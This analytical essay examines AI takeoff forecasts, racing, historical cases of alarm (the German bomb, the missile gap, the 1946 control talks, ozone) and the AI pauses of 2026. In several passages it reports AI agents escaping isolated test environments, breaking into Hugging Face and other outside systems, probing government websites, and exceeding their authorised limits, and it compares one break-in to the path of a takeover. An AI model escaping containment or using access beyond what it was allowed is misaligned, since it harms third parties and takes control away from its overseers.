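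METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the following 12 months. But it said it was not confident in this assessment, and it had changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as it learned more. The assessment also addressed only whether progress could continue, not whether more money would speed it up.

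### How racing can delay takeoff

Companies that race have reason to keep their discoveries secret, and secrecy stops other researchers from building on them. Explaining why Anthropic removed so much from METR's report, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing the causes of the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also cited commercial sensitivity, so Anthropic had both safety and competitive reasons for secrecy.

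Secrecy could slow algorithmic progress enough to cancel what a race gains from extra computing power. In the worked example, racing raised the growth of training compute from 5-fold to 7-fold a year and brought the threshold forward from 2.55 to 2.27 years. If secrecy also cut the growth of algorithmic efficiency from 3-fold to 2-fold a year, effective compute would grow 14-fold a year, and the threshold would arrive after 2.62 years, slightly later than without a race. The race in this example speeds up the takeoff only if algorithmic efficiency grows more than about 2.1-fold a year. Growth probably stays above that rate as long as researchers move between companies and take ideas with them, but a government project with strict vetting could stop that movement too.

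Export controls slow AI development in the country they target, but the date of takeoff depends on the company that gets there first. Controls on chip sales to China would therefore delay takeoff only if a Chinese company would otherwise have been first, or if a larger lead made American companies feel safe enough to slow down. If neither is true, the controls may bring takeoff forward slightly by leaving more chips for American buyers.

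Sabotage is the clearest way a race could delay takeoff. If an attack destroyed half of the leader's computing power at the start of a 12-month takeoff and nobody replaced it, the takeoff would take 17 months under the square-root rule. An attack on shared suppliers, such as a chip factory, could hold back every competitor. Even the threat of sabotage diverts money from research to protection. These delays come with the risk of war, so no one should count them as a benefit of racing.

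### How much extra spending would matter

The growth rates in the worked example and the square-root rule can be combined to show how much a lasting increase in the leader's computing power would achieve:

| Increase in computing power | Takeoff starts earlier by | A 12-month takeoff lasts | Takeoff ends earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 day | 11.9 months | 3 days |
| 10% | 13 days | 11.4 months | 1.0 month |
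| 25% | 1.0 month | 10.7 months | 2.3 months |
| 50% | 1.8 months | 9.8 months | 4.0 months |
| 100% | 3.1 months | 8.5 months | 6.6 months |
| 200% | 4.9 months | 6.9 months | 9.9 months |

A forecast would have to raise computing power by about a tenth to bring the end of takeoff forward by a month. A tenth of what the four big technology companies planned to spend in 2026 is over $70 billion, and the increase would have to grow with their budgets each year. If supply were as tight as in the example above, it would take 50% more spending to get 10% more computing power. If Aschenbrenner's fund had put its remaining $10 billion into data centres and kept adding the same proportion to the companies' spending every year, takeoff would end about four days earlier.

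Forecasts are more likely to have an effect of this size through many investors than through one fund. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than on current revenue. If widespread belief in a fast takeoff accounted for a fifth of the leading company's computing power, that belief would have brought the end of takeoff forward by a little over two months. How much of the spending depends on the belief is unknown, since investors who expect large profits but no fast takeoff would fund many of the same chip purchases.

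Two months is too little to notice in a forecast uncertain by years, but it could matter a great deal in a close race. In *AI 2027*, the American company has a two-month lead left when its researchers begin to distrust their newest system. Two months is also half the testing time in the four-generation example.

In the invented example near the beginning, a forecast hastened takeoff by 2.1 years, which is a much larger effect. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, starting takeoff 2.1 years earlier would require about 300 times as much computing power. Spending alone could hasten takeoff that much only if progress would otherwise have been far slower. If effective compute doubled each year, about four times as much computing power would be enough.

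Decisions about when to stop and test can move the date as much as very large budgets can. In the four-generation example, skipping all the tests saves four months, about as much as a 50% increase in computing power saves in the table. A three-month halt at every leading company before takeoff would cancel out the earlier start from doubling computing power. A forecast could therefore hasten or delay takeoff by months without changing any budget, if it persuaded the people in charge to skip the tests or order such a halt.

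## When alarm has led to racing and when to restraint

Alarming forecasts about technology have pushed governments toward both racing and restraint before. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped lead the United States to build its own, and fear of Soviet missiles later helped lead it to build a large missile force. Scientists who warned that nuclear weapons endangered everyone failed to bring them under international control, but warnings about the ozone layer led to a treaty that worked. The AI warnings of 2026 have had mixed results so far. Companies paused some of their work, mostly after their systems had broken into other people's computers, and the US government refused to slow down.

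### Two false alarms about a rival

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had drafted. They warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the previous December. Roosevelt set up a committee, but at first it received only $6,000 for experiments. He didn't approve a serious effort until October 1941, after British scientists had calculated that a bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943.

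In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note that the German nuclear programme did not progress far. Its scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, because he had joined it only to keep Germany from being first. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and they tested a bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

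Einstein's letter was therefore a hastening forecast rather than a self-fulfilling one. It helped the United States build nuclear weapons sooner, but Germany, the country he had feared, never built them. The American use of the bomb then led the Soviet Union to speed up its own project and Britain to restart one, so the United States ended up in a race with the Soviet Union instead of Germany.

The next alarm came after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. A committee of outside experts warned President Eisenhower that Soviet long-range missiles might be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground by 1959. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles within a few years. Many politicians believed in this "missile gap", including John F. Kennedy, who campaigned on it. Eisenhower, who had secret photographs from spy planes, doubted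 the gap existed and resisted the largest spending requests.

In September 1961, using satellite photographs of much of the Soviet Union, American analysts cut their estimate of existing Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four. Kennedy's defence secretary had privately told reporters in February that there was no missile gap, but the administration went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

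By 1970 the Soviet Union did have more long-range missiles than the United States. It might have built them anyway, but the American build-up, which the false forecast had helped to justify, gave it a strong reason to. The missile gap may therefore be the closest historical parallel to what critics of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* fear. In both historical episodes, good information about the rival arrived before the weapons did but hardly slowed the programme.

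### The failure of international control in 1946

Scientists also warned about the bomb itself. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August of a postwar arms race. After Hiroshima, many scientists and some officials called for international control of atomic energy, and in December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission to study it.

In March 1946 a group of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority own or run the most dangerous parts of the atomic industry, such as uranium mines and enrichment plants. In June Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a revised plan that added penalties no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries ban and destroy the weapons first. Each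 side asked the other to take the first risk, and the talks failed by the end of the year.

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the failure had more than one sufficient cause. The two powers distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had. They also find that some of the support for control was tenuous or cynical. But the scientists were right to forecast an arms race. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, though Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected it to need as long as 20 years.

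AI is in some ways harder to control than nuclear technology, because companies are developing it for profit, its dangers are less obvious than a bomb's, and outsiders can verify less of what is going on. Other differences are more encouraging. Today's great powers know more about each other than Truman's and Stalin's officials did, and their interests conflict less completely. Zaidi and Dafoe regard the failed 1946 talks as a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed. They therefore recommend learning from how officials formed their beliefs at each step rather than from the failure itself.

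### Why the ozone warning worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs, gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Losing ozone would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. Manufacturers disputed the theory, but the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. Action then slowed, partly because scientists' estimates of the eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2 and 4% in 1984.

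British scientists reported in May 1985 that October ozone levels over Antarctica had fallen by about a third since the 1970s. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, though scientists had not yet settled what caused the ozone loss. The governments later agreed to stop production almost completely.

CFCs were easier to control than the bomb for several reasons. Every country shared the danger, and none could gain power over another by using more CFCs. A few large companies made most of the gases, so governments could check production. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join.

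Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs endangered the ozone layer, though nobody had predicted the Antarctic hole. The forecast of severe worldwide loss became self-defeating because governments acted on it. NASA scientists later simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, and two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. Someone who looked only at the actual outcome might conclude that the warning had been exaggerated.

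### Why national security tends to win

Nathan Sears, the Canadian political scientist whose work Aschenbrenner's 2024 critic drew on, asked in his doctoral dissertation why states put national security ahead of humanity's survival. His answer, according to the abstract reproduced in the online memorial *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, is that no world authority can act on humanity's behalf, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Leaders have room to cooperate if they see a technology as a danger to everyone, but they compete if they fear a rival getting it first.

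Sears names three influences on which view prevails: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups the government listens to and what they want, and what leaders believe about the threat. He developed the theory from work on securitisation and applied it to three cases: the attempt to control atomic energy, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014.

American officials in 2026 often saw the danger as Sears's theory predicts for a period of rivalry. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later, House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast called America the superhero and China the supervillain of the contest, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026).

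The Biological Weapons Convention complicates the theory, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed it during the Cold War. But the United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, when its nuclear weapons deterred attack. The treaty included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The rivals therefore agreed to give up a weapon that one of them hardly needed, and the agreement did not restrain the other. The failure of the 1946 talks is also weaker evidence for Sears than it seems. If the failure had several causes, each sufficient on its own, nobody can tell whether a different view of the danger would have prevented it.

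Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work to study the history of the atomic bomb. In his summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, he explains that the world had its best chance to give up nuclear weapons when leaders were least convinced of the danger. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people recognised the threat, armies, alliances and budgets depended on the weapons, so getting rid of them had become hard.

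Nuclear weapons also seem to make major wars rarer while making the worst war far more destructive. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, the risk is about 4% over a president's four-year term but 63% over a century, so each government has reason to leave the problem to the next. Rendall cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war might well kill them, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems.

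He thinks AI could follow the same pattern, and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which kills everyone. Suppose the next rung always has a 10% chance of being the top one. A climber who cares only about money expects to have 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 times as much after the next step, and would stop only if the chance of death exceeded 80%. But the chance of surviving ten steps is only 35%.

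A forecast of fast takeoff could weaken this temptation, because a president who expects superintelligence in 2027 cannot leave the danger to a successor. By Rendall's reasoning, forecasts of near-term danger should therefore encourage restraint more than forecasts of distant danger, if leaders believe them. But a treaty might then come too late, since governments took 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper to agree on the Montreal Protocol.

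### The warnings and pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic moved away from restraint by rewriting its safety policy and dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new policy in effect made the company's caution depend on its position in the race, because Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

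Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to create international tools for slowing development if AI began to advance beyond human control, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter, and he discussed such tools with the White House. Because the tools were meant for later use, his company could support the request without slowing down that summer.

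The companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

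Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators to work permanently inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate worldwide. According to Common Dreams (2026), one of his two reasons for changing his mind was that AI systems at Anthropic had increasingly helped develop their successors since about the summer. Altman agreed within an hour and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

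None of these replies committed a company to a slower pace. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before. Amodei may sincerely want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone, since holding back while a rival races was the worst outcome in the earlier examples modeling the race. The evaluators could make a joint slowdown easier to check, but their presence alone doesn't slow anyone down.

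President Trump and Vice President Vance rejected both the idea of slowing down and the people proposing it. When asked about slowing down on 13 September, Trump said that America was ahead of China and should stay there. The next day he said that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president, and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI pleased only China. Vance called companies' requests for government regulation a Trojan horse.

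In late September, OpenAI stopped more of its work after further misconduct by its agents. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites. The Press Trust of India instead reported that the pause came after an agent escaped internet restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI then shelved the October release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

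Two agreements followed in the same fortnight. On 25 September, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence. The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Neither agreement limits how fast anyone may develop AI, though the incident channel could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

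### Whether forecasts or incidents caused the pauses

The pauses of August and September followed break-ins that had already happened, so they are poor evidence that forecasts produce restraint. The same goes for the White House's move towards oversight in the spring, which Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) also attributes to Anthropic's Mythos and similar models. On 7 August, OpenAI did act on a prediction. It paused internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter controls, saying it could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach the highest risk level in its safety framework. But this prediction was about a model it had already trained, not a takeoff a year or more away.

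Earlier forecasts may still have influenced how people interpreted the incidents. Suppose one official puts a 2% chance on the theory that AI agents will escape human control, and another puts it at 20% because of a forecast. If the Hugging Face break-in was ten times as likely under the theory as it would be otherwise, the first official should now put the chance at 17% and the second at 71%. The same incident could then persuade the second official to support a pause and the first only to support better security.

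Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, argues that the break-in followed almost the same path as an attempted AI takeover would (Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control. His argument is stronger than pure extrapolation because he bases his forecast on an incident, but that incident lacked the two features that would turn a break-in into a takeover.

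The pauses were short and partial. At the growth rates used earlier, a company could make up for a complete two-week halt with about 11% more computing power. By 26 November OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #196*). A pause after an incident usually ends when the company believes it has fixed the fault, but a pause based on a forecast of takeoff would have to last until AI was safe to develop further. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they will pause after an incident, but not yet that they will pause because of a forecast.

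### November's warnings and the official response

Two prominent groups of forecasters used their November forecasts to argue for a pause. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues called it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier AI. Mowshowitz reports that they preferred an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Some critics had blamed *AI 2027* for encouraging a race, but its team was now using a shorter forecast to argue for restraint.

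In an interview on 16 November, Paul Christiano estimated a one in three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government would exist within a year unless developers slowed down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He wanted AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could keep their models and research secret. Otherwise, he thought, China could steal superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

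Christiano had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking for himself. His case for a pause includes the same fear of Chinese theft that led Aschenbrenner to call for an American victory. This may help win support in Washington, because an official who worries only about China could back the pause too, though that official might want to end it as soon as the companies were secure. Christiano wants more than security before development resumes. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz quotes Christiano's concern that risk assessment and governance are not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

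Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025 and now leads AI at Meta, said later in November that superintelligence was arriving and that the next year would matter greatly. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI and urged the industry to leave its default path. In Common Dreams' report on the statement, the statistician Will Fithian objected that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari cited the warnings when they called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders had introduced a bill for this with Representative Greg Casar in September, so Wang's statement gave them another argument for an existing plan.

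The White House did not adopt a pause. In early November it said that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force", commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The government's AI testing centre had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. No direct White House reply to Christiano or Wang is known. By the end of November the country had a national policy on screening orders for synthetic genetic material, which addresses one danger of advanced AI without slowing its development.

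Congress may do more in 2027. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, and four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, Rob Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Democrats would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 House Republicans to override a veto. Wiblin thinks that would be hard at present levels of concern, but he expects both parties to support tighter security at AI companies and stronger export controls. Those measures suit both people who want to beat China and people who want to slow AI development.

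### Conditions that seem to favour restraint

Comparing the ozone treaty with the three nuclear cases suggests five conditions that may help alarm lead to restraint. Some judgements in this table are debatable, especially those about AI.

| | Danger shared by both sides | Visible evidence | Affordable substitute | Working verification | Trusted messenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1939–45 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
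| Missile gap, 1957–61 | No | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Atomic control, 1946 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Ozone, 1974–87 | Yes | Yes, from 1985 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not yet | Disputed |

A danger counts as shared here only if each government believes it could be harmed by its own project as well as by its rival's. Xi has insisted that AI remain under human control, and the US government agreed to discuss superintelligence with China. But Trump and Bessent spoke mainly about the danger of losing a lead, which only a rival can cause.

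Visible evidence helped with ozone, but the highly visible destruction of Hiroshima did not save international control of nuclear weapons. The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026), in *History of the Present*, doubts that even an AI disaster on that scale would unite humanity. He points out that 25 years passed between Hiroshima and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the first AI disaster would not hurt all countries and companies equally. A country that escaped it might see a chance to move ahead. The break-ins of 2026 were also visible, but they did much less harm than AI's critics fear in the future.

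The substitute for superintelligence would presumably be existing AI and specialised systems for medicine or engineering. Fithian suggests that society could take time to adapt to today's AI while governments negotiate. This could preserve many of the economic benefits, as other refrigerants preserved refrigeration. But these substitutes would offer nothing to a government that wants a decisive strategic advantage, because no ordinary product provides the power to dominate a rival.

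Verification of AI development is still at an early stage. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, who could check what happens inside those companies. OpenAI has also proposed judging the industry's pace by how well each company's models learn to predict text. Outsiders could use these figures to detect a broken promise to slow down if every company used the same test and the results could be checked independently. But Chinese officials would have little reason to trust figures that American companies had chosen and measured themselves.

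How officials respond to a warning depends partly on who gives it, because most of them cannot judge the technical claims themselves. Maria Curi reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that critics attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI. Vance suspects that executives who ask for regulation want to protect their own companies. Trump might listen more readily to the science advisers he has asked for a report, if they conclude that the danger is real. On ozone, governments could rely on scientific assessments from national and international bodies, and DuPont's support came after years of research by scientists with no commercial interest in the issue.

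Four historical cases are far too few to establish which of these conditions matter. Suppose restraint follows an alarm exactly when every condition on some list holds. The five conditions can form 31 lists, and 24 of them fit all four cases, even if each "partly" or "disputed" counts as a yes. An affordable substitute alone would fit all four cases, and so would working verification alone. The conditions also come from looking back at cases with known outcomes, which makes a good fit easy to find.

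The cases are also hardly independent, since three of the four concern nuclear weapons and the same few governments. Even if they were a random sample of technological alarms, one success in four would be consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 81%. Ozone differs from the other cases in many ways that the table leaves out. For example, CFCs were never a weapon, which may explain the result better than any of the five conditions.
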